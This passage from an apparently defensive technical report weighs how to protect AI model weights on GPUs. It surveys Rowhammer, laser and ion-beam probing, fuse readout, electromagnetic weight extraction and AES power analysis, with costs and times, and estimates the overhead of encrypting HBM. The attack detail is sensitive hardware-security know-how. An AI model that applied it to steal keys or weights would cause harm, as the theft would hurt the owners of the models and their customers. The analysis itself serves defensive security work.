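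The absence of flips on the A100 and A30 is weak evidence that they are safe. The A100 test used GPUHammer's access pattern, which found only a few flips even on the vulnerable A6000. The A30 test used GPUThor's stronger patterns, but these were tuned to GDDR6, and the test covered only 1 GB of memory. Lin and colleagues suggest that the A100 may have a higher threshold or a different defence, and that error correction inside the memory chips may hide single flips. The H100's HBM3 also has this kind of error correction. An attack tuned to HBM could still succeed, as GPUThor did on GDDR6 after a year of much weaker attacks.

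Confidential mode gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine, which removes one route of attack by keeping other customers' programs off the GPU. The risk remains if the model's owner lets outsiders run their own code on the same GPU, for instance to customise the model. A corrupted page table could then give that code access to the weights. The owner can avoid this by never running untrusted code on a GPU that holds valuable weights.

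### What encryption and MACs do to a flipped bit

On a GPU with encrypted memory, Rowhammer changes the ciphertext stored in the memory chip. A page-table entry in GPUThor's attack is 16 bytes, exactly one AES block, so it illustrates the difference between the encryption methods.

| Protection | Effect of one flipped bit in a page-table entry |
|---|---|
| None | One bit of the entry changes, as the attacker planned |
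| Counter-mode encryption | The same bit of the decrypted entry changes |
| AES-XTS | The whole entry becomes random |
| Encryption with a MAC | The GPU detects the change and can reject the entry |

Counter mode alone therefore does not stop the attack, while under AES-XTS its success depends on chance. The entry uses 25 bits to select a page of memory, and 48 GB of memory has about 24,600 pages of 2 MB. A random value would point to a real page only about once in 1,400 tries, and other bits in the entry would also have to be correct. Most failures would crash the program, but GPUThor found between 800 and 3,600 flips an hour, so a patient attacker might eventually succeed.

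Either method should also make flips harder to cause. More than half of GPUThor's flips appeared when the target row held only ones and the surrounding rows held only zeros. An attacker cannot write that pattern into encrypted memory without knowing what ciphertext the GPU will store.

A MAC would almost certainly detect any number of bit flips, whereas three can defeat ECC, because the attacker cannot predict which changes will pass the MAC check. Rowhammer can't restore an old block along with its matching MAC, so defending against it does not require a freshness guarantee. Lin and colleagues list such integrity protection among the defences that would prevent their exploits, though it takes up some memory.

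The GPU has to check the MAC before it uses the data. If it continued to run for 10 milliseconds after a failed check, as the A6000 does after an ECC error, an attacker could still use a corrupted entry. A MAC can't repair corrupted data, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service could keep crashing the GPU. On the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor already causes about one crash an hour. ECC would still be useful alongside a MAC because it can repair ordinary errors without stopping the GPU.

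Neither encryption nor a MAC protects against faults injected into the GPU die. A voltage or laser fault could change data after decryption or make the memory controller skip the MAC check.

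## Chip probing and side-channel experiments

Chip makers use lasers, ion beams and electron microscopes to look for faults in their chips, and attackers can use the same machines to steal data. Researchers have used them to read an encryption key and decrypted data from FPGAs, fuse bits from a microcontroller, and signals travelling between dies on a silicon interposer. No one appears to have published an attack that reads HBM signals in a GPU, but the interposer experiment suggests that a sealed package protects these signals less than vendors assume. Other attacks measure a chip's electromagnetic emissions from outside. One recovered model weights from small NVIDIA GPUs, but far too slowly to copy a large model.

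### How the methods read a chip

The back of a GPU die faces the cooler and has no wiring on it. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about 1.1 micrometres, so an attacker who removes the cooler and any lid can see the transistors through the back of the die.

In optical probing, the attacker aims an infrared laser at one transistor. The voltage on the transistor changes the reflected light, so the reflection follows the signal. The change is so faint that the attacker has to record the same data many times and average the results. Thermal laser stimulation instead uses the laser to warm a memory cell, which changes the current the cell draws in a pattern that depends on the stored bit.

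An electron beam gives a sharper picture. It knocks electrons out of the surface, and the number that reach the detector depends on the voltage at the spot the beam hits. The beam can't pass through thick silicon, so the attacker first has to grind the die down almost to the transistors. A focused ion beam can also make such images, cut holes and lay down metal, for instance to expose a buried wire to a microprobe (a very fine needle).

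| Method | What it has read | Chip | State of the chip | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical probing | Signals at single transistors | 28 nm and 16 nm FPGAs | Running, repeating the same data | Under 10 working days (28 nm) |
| Thermal laser stimulation | A 256-bit key in SRAM | 20 nm FPGA | Off, except for the key memory | $2,100 to develop, then $75 per key |
| Electron-beam probing | Constant and changing voltages | 180 nm logic chip | Running, in a vacuum | No figure |
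| Ion-beam imaging | Antifuses | 40 nm microcontroller | Off and partly destroyed | One day of preparation, then a few hours |
| Microprobing | Wires between two dies | Flash memory inside a package | Running | Relatively cheap equipment |

A specialised laser microscope or an ion-beam system costs several hundred thousand dollars. A state can easily afford both, so the harder problems are the small size of the transistors and keeping the GPU working.

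### Keys and decrypted data from FPGAs

Many FPGAs load their circuit design from a separate memory chip each time they start. Customers can encrypt the design, which the FPGA then decrypts with a key stored on its die. A GPU with encrypted HBM would work similarly.

In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017) attacked an FPGA made on a 28 nm process. They read the design from the die after the FPGA had decrypted it, so they did not have to break the encryption. Their microscope could resolve only about 1 micrometre, roughly 35 times the nominal process size, and they did not have to polish the silicon. The optical work and the reverse engineering took less than ten working days. A GPU with encrypted HBM could in principle be attacked the same way, because plaintext weights would still flow from its memory controllers to its caches, although they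 would do so over a very large number of small wires.

Some newer FPGAs count how often they restart and can erase the key after too many attempts, which limits how many repetitions an attacker can average. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues (2018), in *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, avoided this defence by attacking a 20 nm FPGA that was switched off. The FPGA kept its key in a small battery-powered SRAM. They scanned that memory with a laser to heat it one spot at a time, measured the battery current, and recovered all seven test keys without error. Finding the memory and working out the order of its bits took about seven hours, and each further key took under 15 minutes. At a rental price of $300 an hour with an operator, developing the attack would cost about $2,100 and each further key under $75.

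The attack benefited from unusually large memory cells, each about 3 micrometres across and ten times the size of an ordinary SRAM cell on the same process. Lohrke and colleagues estimated that their equipment would work on cells down to about 2 micrometres, or roughly 0.5 with the best lenses. Ordinary cells in a modern GPU are smaller than that. The method also needs a quiet power line, as *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) points out, and a busy GPU does not have one. A GPU designer could therefore make this attack much harder by keeping the memory key in ordinary registers that lose power with the rest of the chip.

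### Reading fuses

The identity key an H100 uses for attestation stays in its fuses when the power is off, so an attacker can take the GPU apart to get it. The best public evidence of how hard this would be comes from the RP2350 challenge, which also prompted Courdesses's laser attack.

The RP2350 stores secrets in antifuses, which start as insulators. Programming a bit ruptures a layer about a nanometre thick and leaves a conducting path. The damage is too small to see with an ordinary electron microscope, and suppliers had described such memory as virtually impossible to read. The known way to read it was to cut out the bits and image them in a more powerful microscope, at around $3,000 per bit. Reading a 256-bit key this way would have cost more than half a million dollars, which might deter a criminal but not a state.

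Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, found a much cheaper way to read the bits stored in antifuses. They dissolved the package in acid, polished away most of the wiring, and scanned the antifuses with an ion beam, which leaves electric charge on the surface. Contacts at programmed bits look bright because the charge drains away, while those at unprogrammed bits keep the charge and look dark. The team needed two practice chips and three days to match physical positions to memory addresses. After that, an attacker needs only one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours on an ion-beam machine, which a university may rent out for about $200 an hour.

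The images show pairs of bits, and a bright contact means at least one of the two is programmed. If the neighbouring row is blank, as Zonenberg and colleagues expect in many products, the whole key is readable. If the neighbouring row holds random data, only about a quarter of the key's bits are certain, which leaves far too many combinations to test.

NVIDIA has not said what kind of fuse holds the H100's identity key. Changing the type would not necessarily help, because an electron microscope can show which metal or silicide fuses are blown once an attacker has removed the layers above them. GPUs made on newer processes have smaller structures than the RP2350, and no one appears to have published a readout of such a GPU's fuses. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend encrypting the stored secret with a circuit hidden among the chip's ordinary logic, because a cipher spread across millions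 of gates is harder to recognise than a fuse array. NVIDIA may already do this.

Fuse readout is probably the most practical attack in this section for a state, because the attacker can buy a GPU and destroy it if necessary, has plenty of time, and doesn't need customer data to be on the chip.

### Smaller transistors and power wiring on the back

*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) argues that optical tools can hardly distinguish single gates at 7 nm and below, because the light's wavelength limits their resolution. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs are made on processes smaller than 7 nm. The FPGA attacks show that the limit is less strict than the process name implies, because an attacker can target larger circuits. However, an attacker would still struggle to pick out one key register among its neighbours with a laser.

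In *Comparative Study of E-beam and Optical Probing Approaches in Attacking the ICs* (Amini, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2024), the optical methods resolved about 200 nanometres at best, while electron beams can reach about 1 nanometre. The optical signals also faded into noise when the circuit switched 100,000 times a second or less, whereas the electron beam could read constant voltages. This would help an attacker steal a memory encryption key, which may stay unchanged in a register for as long as the GPU is on.

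The experiment used a 180 nm chip, so it does not show that the attack works on a GPU. Preparing the sample was laborious: Amini and colleagues ground the silicon to 25 micrometres, cut a trench with an ion beam until about 3.5 micrometres remained, and polished away the rest. Silicon that thin spreads heat poorly, and the chip has to run in a vacuum. A GPU drawing hundreds of watts would probably overheat, but an idle one draws less power and still holds its key. Asadizanjani (2024) writes in *Electron Beam Probing (EBP)* that an attacker could extract data from chips below 7 nm in a few days, but presents no experiment on a security chip to support this.

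A manufacturing change called backside power delivery will soon block the laser's path by putting power wiring behind the transistors, where there is now only bare silicon. According to *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026), this is expected to end laser probing and photon emission, a related method that detects the faint light of switching transistors. Electron-beam probing will need holes cut by an ion beam, and more than ten layers of wiring on the front of the chip will leave few clear paths.

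This protection may not last, because manufacturers still need to probe their own chips to find faults. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada et al., 2025) reports that Intel has a new set of methods for probing chips with backside power. *Die Level Fault Isolation* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025) presents electron-beam work on A16, a TSMC process that also uses backside power. A state could buy or copy these tools. Backside power does not protect GPUs already in use, such as Hopper and Blackwell, because they do not have it.

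### A laser test of the silicon interposer

Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *BOLT* that sealed interposers make it "extremely difficult" to snoop on HBM, and they cite two earlier papers on protected accelerators. Like Gu and colleagues, they did not measure how difficult it is.

According to Zonenberg and colleagues, an attacker can read a flash memory die packaged with a microcontroller by partly opening the package and placing needles on the wires between the two dies. That link has only four large data wires, whereas HBM has thousands of microscopic ones, so needles are a poor tool for copying HBM's contents.

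Laser probing does not require contact with the wires. In *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques*, Deric, Mitard and colleagues (2024) tested it on an AMD FPGA with three 16 nm dies side by side on a silicon interposer, much as a GPU sits beside its HBM. They took off the heat sink, prised off the lid with a chisel and wiped away the thermal paste, then aimed the laser at the transistors that drive signals onto the interposer's wires.

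These transistors have to push a signal through several millimetres of wire, so they are large and were easier to find and read than ordinary circuits on the same die. The researchers needed a couple of hours to locate them on an unfamiliar chip, and could then recognise the right area by eye in minutes. They read individual wires while the FPGA ran, averaging up to 100 repetitions. The FPGA could barely detect the attack, because even at full power the laser delayed a signal by 0.8 picoseconds, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of a normal temperature change.

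The experiment by Deric and colleagues is the closest public test of the claim about sealed packages, and it contradicts part of that claim. Gu and colleagues warned that opening the package would probably destroy the silicon, but Deric and colleagues never cut into it. In their FPGA, the wires between dies were an easier target than the circuits inside the dies.

HBM would still be harder to read, for several reasons:

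- The test signal switched at 100 MHz. Each data wire in an H100's HBM carries about 5 billion bits per second, and at a lower voltage, which weakens the reflection.
- When the GPU reads a weight, the driving transistors are in the base die, underneath the DRAM layers, where a laser cannot easily reach them. The attacker would have to watch the GPU's end of the wire. HBM's data wires carry traffic both ways, so the GPU's own large drivers stay connected during a read and might reveal the incoming signal.
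- The FPGA idled at 65 to 75 °C without its heat sink. A GPU running a large model would need a cooler that lets infrared light through, such as a diamond window.

The need for repetition would be less of an obstacle. A GPU generating text reads the same weights in much the same order for every token, so the owner's normal use would supply the repetitions. Ten minutes of text generation would repeat each weight about 20,000 times, far more than in the FPGA experiment. The H100's five active stacks have 5,120 data wires. If an attacker could align the laser with each wire and record its signal in ten minutes, one GPU would take about five weeks. A one-terabyte model on thirteen GPUs would take more than a year with one microscope.

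No one has shown that ten minutes per wire is achievable, and the signal may be too weak no matter how many repetitions are averaged. But the estimate suggests that the attack is worth considering for a patient state with several microscopes, particularly if it rents out the server and can leave the GPU running. Deric and colleagues suggest combining the data with a fresh random stream at every transfer, which would stop an attacker from averaging repetitions. For HBM, this would require matching circuits in the base die. If the GPU encrypted its HBM, five weeks of probing would produce only ciphertext.

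### Weights from electromagnetic emission

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emission vary slightly with the numbers it processes. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used these variations to recover weights from two of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers. They removed the heat sink and held a probe between capacitors on the circuit board, without opening the chip.

A neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. The GPU cannot do this in one step, so it keeps a running sum:

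s_new = s_old + w·x

The attacker knows the input x and the previous sum, and tries every plausible value of the weight w. For each guess, the attacker calculates the new sum and counts the ones in its binary form, because the number of ones usually affects the emission. The right guess is the one whose predictions best match the recordings.

Suppose the previous sum is zero, the weight is either 3 or 5, and the attacker feeds in 1, 2 and 3.

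| Guess | Sums | Sums in binary | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 0011, 0110, 1001 | 2, 2, 2 |
| w = 5 | 5, 10, 15 | 0101, 1010, 1111 | 2, 2, 4 |

If the third recording stands out from the other two, the weight is 5. On a real GPU, the noise from all the other calculations is much larger than this signal. Horvath and colleagues needed up to 20 million recordings for the 16-bit weights on the older Jetson Nano, and collecting them took ten days. They had 35,330 candidates for each weight, and testing them took about six minutes. They extracted 9,564 of the millions of parameters in a standard image classifier on the Jetson Nano, and 316 on the newer Jetson Orin Nano.

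*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, concludes that even commercial GPU platforms with closed software are vulnerable. TPUXtract, an attack on Google's small Edge TPU, also measured electromagnetic emission but recovered only the types and sizes of the network's layers, not its weights.

The two Jetsons have one and eight streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic, while an H100 has 132. Horvath and colleagues suggest placing a probe over each unit, and they think a state could extract a full model. They may be right about the image classifier, but an H100 can hold 40 billion 16-bit weights. At six minutes per weight, the analysis would take the researchers' graphics card about 450,000 years. A state could divide the work among many faster GPUs, but training a comparable model would probably take less computing power.

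Encrypting HBM would not stop this attack, because the leak comes from arithmetic on decrypted weights. The main protection is that the attack is slow, which supports the view of RAND's experts that nobody could extract a full set of weights this way.

### From terabytes to a key

A thief has to copy the 640 billion bits in a full H100's HBM whether or not they are encrypted, but an encrypted copy is useless without the key, which is 256 bits long, or 512 for the form of AES-XTS that uses two 256-bit keys. A side channel too slow to copy the weights may be fast enough to extract a key. Encryption therefore never makes the theft easier, but the designer has to protect the one small circuit that holds the key against methods that posed little threat to the weights.

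Power analysis of AES works like the attack on the Jetsons but needs far fewer guesses. The attacker knows an input byte p and guesses the matching byte k of the first round key. For each guess, the attacker calculates S(p ⊕ k), where S is AES's fixed public table, and compares the number of ones in the result with the measured power. Each byte takes 256 guesses, so a 256-bit key takes about 8,000. Lohrke and colleagues cite earlier studies that used power analysis to extract keys from the decryption circuits of several FPGA families.

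No published study appears to have done this to a memory-encryption engine in a CPU or GPU. The choice of cipher mode would affect the attack. In counter mode, the input to AES is the address and the counter, so an attacker who knows or can predict both can test guesses about the key without reading the HBM wires. In AES-XTS, the mask hides the input to the main encryption, but the engine usually calculates the mask by encrypting the address under the second key, so the attacker could attack that step first.

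An H100 moves the equivalent of about 200 billion AES blocks per second to and from its HBM. Encrypting this traffic would take many AES engines working in parallel. Noise from the others would hide each engine's signal, but the attacker would never run short of data. Limiting restarts, as FPGAs do, would not help, because the GPU decrypts memory continuously.

Changing the key often is a more promising defence. At 3 terabytes per second, reading and rewriting 80 GB under a new key takes about 50 milliseconds, so a GPU could do it every minute using less than 0.1 percent of its bandwidth. The attacker would then have a minute to find each key. Designers can also build AES circuits that leak less, though these take up more silicon area.

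### What memory addresses reveal

Ordinary memory encryption leaves addresses visible, so an attacker who taps the address wires can follow a program's access pattern, the order in which it uses memory. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by watching memory and PCIe traffic.

If the memory contents are encrypted, the pattern of memory accesses would reveal more about a language model's structure than about its weights. A long run of reads from one region suggests a layer, and the length of the run gives the layer's size. In the simplest designs, the GPU reads every layer in the same order for every token, so further observation adds little. Many large models contain groups of weights called experts and use only a few of them for each token. The choice of experts depends on the text, so the addresses also reveal something about what the user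 wrote.

The start of the calculation can reveal even more, because a language model first looks up each token of the prompt in a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. If the rows are 16 KB long and the GPU reads the row that starts 16,000 KB into the table, the token is number 1,000. An attacker who knows the vocabulary could recover the user's prompt without decrypting anything. This leak is minor for the owner of the weights, but it could defeat the purpose of encryption for a customer with confidential documents.

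General methods for hiding access patterns shuffle the data constantly and add dummy reads. Guo and colleagues measured slowdowns of more than 2,000 times for databases protected this way. Their own design was up to 480 times faster than earlier ones because it kept the sensitive bookkeeping in HBM, which they assumed nobody could observe. That assumption fails if a laser can read the wires between dies.

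A GPU could hide the token lookup with less overhead by reading the whole table every time. The table has 128,000 rows of 16 KB, or about 2 GB in total, which an H100 could read in under a millisecond.

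## Silicon measurements: area, power and delay of AES at HBM bandwidth

No manufacturer has published the area, power or delay that encrypting HBM would add, but they can be estimated by scaling measurements of AES circuits on real chips to a GPU's memory bandwidth. For AES-256 on NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, the encryption engines would probably take up about 1 percent of the silicon or less and draw roughly 30 to 130 watts, which is 1 to 5 percent of the GPU's power. Reads would take up to about 10 nanoseconds longer, but a GPU can mostly hide that delay, so the main overhead is power, which is well short of prohibitive.

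### How many engines a GPU needs

AES encrypts a 16-byte block in a series of rounds, 10 for a 128-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key. A fully pipelined engine has separate hardware for every round and works like an assembly line, so it finishes one block at every tick of its clock. At 2 GHz it handles

16 bytes × 2 billion per second = 32 GB/s

Dividing a GPU's memory bandwidth by 32 GB/s gives the number of engines.

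| GPU | Memory bandwidth | Pipelined engines at 2 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1.6 TB/s | 50 |
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 105 |
| B200 | About 8 TB/s | 250 |
| Rubin | 19.2 TB/s | 600 |

The Rubin figure comes from NVIDIA's current specifications, which list 288 GB of HBM4 at 19.2 TB/s. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reports that NVIDIA had earlier promised more bandwidth, so older descriptions of Rubin would give a higher count.

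These counts are for counter mode, which needs one AES calculation per 16-byte block. AES-XTS also has to encrypt the address to make its mask. *Counter-light Memory Encryption* (Wang, Kotra and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which the four 16-byte parts of a 64-byte memory block share one encrypted address, and a simple multiplication adapts it to each part. AES-XTS could then use five AES calculations per memory block, compared with four for counter mode, and Rubin would need 750 engines.

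The 2 GHz clock speed is an assumption, and measured chips give it mixed support. Mathew, Sheikh and colleagues (2011), in *53 Gbps native GF(24)2 composite-field AES-encrypt/decrypt accelerator for content-protection*, built a 45 nm engine with hardware for two rounds. An AES-128 block passes through that hardware five times, so the throughput of 53 gigabits per second implies a clock of about 2.1 GHz. But *A 100-Gbps Fault-Injection Attack-Resistant AES-256 Engine* (2023) describes a newer engine made in Intel 4, a process of roughly the same class as the ones NVIDIA uses. It has separate hardware for every round, and if it finishes one block per clock cycle, 100 gigabits per second implies a clock of only 0.78 GHz. The B200 would need 640 such engines and Rubin 1,536.

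Commercial designs can have much higher throughput per engine. Rambus' *ICE-IP-63 High-Speed Inline Cipher Engine* is a circuit design that chip makers can license in sizes from 100 gigabits to 2.4 terabits per second. Rubin's memory bandwidth equals that of 64 engines of the largest size. Rambus developed the design for network traffic rather than memory, but its range of sizes shows why area and energy per unit of bandwidth are more useful measures than the number of engines alone.

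### Area and energy of published circuits

Mathew and colleagues' engine occupies 0.052 square millimetres and drew 125 milliwatts at 1.1 volts. Dividing the power by the throughput gives the energy per bit:

125 milliwatts ÷ 53 gigabits per second = 2.4 picojoules per bit

With AES-256, throughput fell to 38 gigabits per second, almost exactly the drop expected from four extra rounds. On a chip made in 2011, encryption at HBM bandwidth would have taken a lot of area and power. Matching a B200's bandwidth with AES-128 would take about 1,200 of these engines, which in 45 nm silicon would cover 63 square millimetres and draw 150 watts. For Rubin, the totals would be 151 square millimetres and 362 watts.

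*SecureLoop* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared three AES designs, and its figures show why smaller engines don't save area at high bandwidth. The paper measures area in gates, a unit of logic equal to about four transistors.

| Design | Ticks per block | Gates in one engine | Gates for one block per tick | Energy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelined | 1 | 78,800 | 78,800 | 1.3 pJ |
| Parallel | 11 | 9,200 | 101,000 | 1.5 pJ |
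| Serial | 336 | 3,000 | 1,008,000 | 6.0 pJ |

The serial engine is tiny, but matching the throughput of one pipelined engine takes 336 of them, which together occupy nearly 13 times the area and use almost five times the energy.

*GuardNN* (2020), the most optimistic published estimate, estimates that encryption would add 0.3 percent to the area and 1.8 percent to the power of Google's first TPU, using 344 small AES engines in a 28 nm process. Each engine occupies 0.0031 square millimetres, draws 3.85 milliwatts and handles about 1 gigabit per second. Together they handle about 43 GB/s, because the first TPU had slow memory. The B200 has nearly 190 times that bandwidth and would need about 65,000 of the same engines, which would occupy 200 square millimetres of 28 nm silicon and draw 249 watts. *GuardNN*'s percentages therefore do not apply to a GPU with HBM, although its conclusion that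 the overhead is acceptable may.

### Scaling to a current process

Blackwell uses a 5 nm-class process and Rubin a 3 nm-class one, so the older measurements need adjusting. For Mathew and colleagues' 45 nm engine, a reasonable assumption is a 10- to 30-fold reduction in area. Circuit dimensions have shrunk less than the process names suggest, since a true reduction from 45 to 5 nm would cut area by a factor of 81. AES is almost entirely logic, which has shrunk more than on-chip memory, but a fast circuit also needs space for wiring.

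Energy has improved less. The energy of switching a circuit rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 1.1 to about 0.7 volts cuts it by a factor of 2.5. Smaller transistors and shorter wires cut it further, and a total factor between 4 and 10 seems plausible. Dividing the energy figures for the pipelined engine in *SecureLoop* and for Mathew and colleagues' engine by this factor gives a range of 0.13 to 0.6 picojoules per bit for AES-128.

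Power then follows from a simple formula:

power = bandwidth in bits per second × energy per bit

At 19.2 TB/s, or 153.6 terabits per second, AES encryption that uses 0.1 picojoules per bit draws about 15 watts. At 1 picojoule per bit, it draws about 154 watts.

The low area estimate in the next table uses the gate count of *SecureLoop*'s pipelined engine and assumes 20 million gates fit in a square millimetre. The high area estimate uses Mathew and colleagues' engine, shrunk by a factor of only 10. AES-256 adds 40 percent to both area and power because it has 14 rounds instead of 10.

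| Cipher | B200: area | B200: power | Rubin: area | Rubin: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 1–6 mm² | 8–38 W | 2–15 mm² | 20–91 W |
| AES-256 | 1–9 mm² | 12–53 W | 3–21 mm² | 28–127 W |

These estimates are for counter mode at full memory bandwidth. AES-XTS would increase them by up to a quarter because it also has to compute the address mask. The estimates leave out buffers, key storage and the wiring between the engines and the memory controllers. If the engines were limited to 0.78 GHz, the areas would be about 2.6 times larger, but the power would hardly change because the GPU would still encrypt the same number of bits per second.

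A B200 has two GPU dies of about 800 square millimetres each. The worst case for Rubin in the table would take up 1.3 percent of a similar area, or a little over 3 percent with the slower clock. Counting transistors gives an even smaller share and doesn't depend on a guess about density. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, and 250 of *SecureLoop*'s pipelined engines would use about 79 million, or 0.04 percent.

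Power is a more serious concern. AES-256 would add 1 to 5 percent to the power draw of a 1,000-watt B200. Under NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of the CPUs, networking and cooling. Encryption would again take 1 to 5 percent of the total, as much power as 450 to 2,000 of the GPUs. It would use less power during work that does not need the full memory bandwidth, such as much of training. Text generation comes closer to using the full bandwidth.

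Engineers commonly estimate that an HBM2 access uses about 4 picojoules per bit. Encrypting with AES-256 would add 0.2 to 0.8 picojoules per bit, or 5 to 20 percent.

Heat could cause more trouble than the total power suggests, because the engines would give off an estimated 6 to 8 watts per square millimetre, about ten times the average for a B200. A designer would have to spread them out or run them more slowly, which would also save energy. Lowering the voltage of Mathew and colleagues' engine to 0.32 volts cut its energy use from 2.4 to 0.5 picojoules per bit, but its throughput fell to 0.8 gigabits per second, so matching the original speed would have taken 66 engines. The best compromise for a GPU lies somewhere between 0.32 volts and the engine's original voltage. The engines take up so little of the silicon that doubling their number to save power may be worthwhile.

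### The delay on each read

How long a read waits depends on when AES can start. AES-XTS runs the encrypted data through AES, so it cannot start decrypting until the data arrive. Counter mode can start earlier if the GPU already has the counter.

| Mode | While the memory responds | After the data arrive |
|---|---|---|
| AES-XTS | The GPU prepares the address mask | AES-256 takes 14 ticks, or 7 ns at 2 GHz |
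| Counter mode, counter on the GPU | The GPU prepares the keystream | One exclusive-or takes well under 1 ns |
| Counter mode, counter in memory | The GPU waits for the counter | The GPU may still have to finish the keystream |

Wang and colleagues measured the first of these delays on an Intel Xeon Silver 4314, a CPU that encrypts its memory with AES-XTS. They wrote a program in which each read depends on the result of the previous one, switched off prefetching (fetching data before a program requests it), and used far more data than the cache could hold. Turning encryption on added 10 nanoseconds to each memory access. That is close to the delay of an AES circuit designed for a 7 nm process, so the cipher probably accounts for nearly all of the added time.

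Ordinary programs that jump around in memory, such as PageRank and other calculations on large graphs, ran 9 percent slower on average with encryption. Programs that read memory in a regular order slow down much less, because the CPU can prefetch the data and decrypt it in advance.

A GPU should suffer less than the CPU did. Reading from HBM already takes a GPU several hundred nanoseconds, so 10 more is a small proportional increase. GPUs also hide delays by keeping a very large number of requests in progress at once. The amount of extra data that has to be in progress is the bandwidth multiplied by the added delay:

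8 TB/s × 10 ns = 80 KB

The result for Rubin is 192 KB. If a read takes 500 nanoseconds, a B200 at full bandwidth already has about 4 MB in progress, and encryption adds 2 percent to that. Encryption would reduce bandwidth by up to 2 percent if the GPU had no room for more requests, and not at all if it had enough room. The model weights are also the easiest data to handle because the GPU reads them in a predictable order.

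Counter mode would remove most of the remaining delay, but only if the GPU has the counter in time. Fetching counters from memory uses bandwidth, and on a GPU that may hurt performance more than saving a few nanoseconds helps. Wang and colleagues propose a hybrid scheme for CPUs that stores the counter in spare error-correction bits, so it arrives with the data. The scheme keeps the results of common AES calculations in a small table and switches to encryption without counters when the memory is busy. In their evaluation, irregular programs ran at 98 percent of their unencrypted speed.

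### Engines that resist physical attack

Masking is a common defence against power and electromagnetic analysis. The circuit combines its internal values with fresh random numbers so that its power use no longer depends on the real data. (This is unrelated to the address mask in AES-XTS.) To process a secret byte x, for example, the circuit picks a random byte r and works on x ⊕ r and r separately. Most AES steps can be masked with little overhead because they give the same result whether the circuit combines the two parts before or after the step.

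The S-box, AES's fixed substitution table, is the exception. At its core it calculates an inverse, x⁻¹, in a special system of arithmetic, and the inverse of x ⊕ r is not the inverse of x combined with the inverse of r. Correcting for this more than doubles the area, according to *A 7-Gbps SCA-Resistant Multiplicative-Masked AES Engine in Intel 4 CMOS* (2022). The engine described there multiplies by the random number in the S-box instead:

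(x · r)⁻¹ = x⁻¹ · r⁻¹

The circuit can now undo the masking with one multiplication. Multiplication can't mask x when x is zero, because the product is also zero and shows up in the power use. Extra circuits detect and hide that case. The fabricated engine was 65 percent larger and 4 percent slower than an unprotected one. An attacker needed 34,000 to 40,000 times as many measurements to find the key.

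If masking added the same 65 percent to the AES-256 estimates, a masked design for Rubin would cover 5 to 35 square millimetres. If its power rose in proportion, which is a guess, it would draw 46 to 209 watts, or 2 to 8 percent of the GPU's share of the data centre's power. The upper end of that range starts to look like a large overhead. The fabricated engine runs at only 7 gigabits per second, so Rubin would need almost 22,000 of them. Nobody appears to have built a masked engine fast enough for HBM. Such an engine would also need a vast supply of random numbers.

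If an attacker needed 10,000 measurements to find the key of an unprotected engine, they would need about 340 million for the masked engine. A pipelined engine at 2 GHz processes that many blocks in only a sixth of a second. Recording and analysing that many measurements would take much longer, but masking would still work best alongside frequent key changes.

Protection against deliberate faults can add less overhead. Doing every calculation twice and comparing the results doubles the area or the time (Bair, 2023, *Intel Details IPU and New Circuit Innovation at ISSCC 2023*). Intel's 100-gigabit engine instead checks each calculation with smaller circuits, which did not slow it down, and includes a detector for laser pulses. Intel's researchers needed 6.6 million encryptions to extract the key from an unprotected version with a laser. The protection multiplied the number needed by 111 for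 laser attacks and by 10,000 for attacks that lower the supply voltage. *A 4.7-to-5.3Gbps Fault-Injection Attack Resistant AES-256 Engine* describes a slower Intel engine that detects all exploitable faults by repeating each round with a different form of the same arithmetic.

Detecting altered data in memory requires additional hardware. In *SecureLoop*'s pipelined design, the multiplier that computes a MAC has 76 percent as many gates as the AES engine and uses 35 percent as much energy. Adding such multipliers would still keep the area small but would raise power by about a third, not counting the traffic for reading and writing the MACs.

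### Lighter ciphers

AES dates from the late 1990s, and cryptographers have since designed ciphers that need less hardware or have less delay. A talk published by NIST (2022) reports that the building blocks of some finalists in NIST's lightweight cipher competition have a third of the delay and 40% of the area of existing NIST standards.

The US National Security Agency has proposed ARADI, a cipher specifically for memory, with a 256-bit key and 16 simple rounds. *ARADI and LLAMA* (Greene, Motley and Weeks, 2024) compares it with a commercial AES engine in a 65 nm process.

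| Engine | Gates | Throughput | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 125,000 | 16 Gbps | 59.0 ns |
| ARADI, one round per tick | 110,000 | 114 Gbps | 17.9 ns |
| ARADI, eight rounds per tick | 218,000 | 24 Gbps | 10.6 ns |

In this comparison, ARADI has seven times the throughput of AES in a slightly smaller circuit, but its lead would shrink against a well-designed AES engine. The AES engine used here runs at only 237.5 MHz and has more gates than *SecureLoop*'s pipelined engine, which finishes a block every clock cycle.

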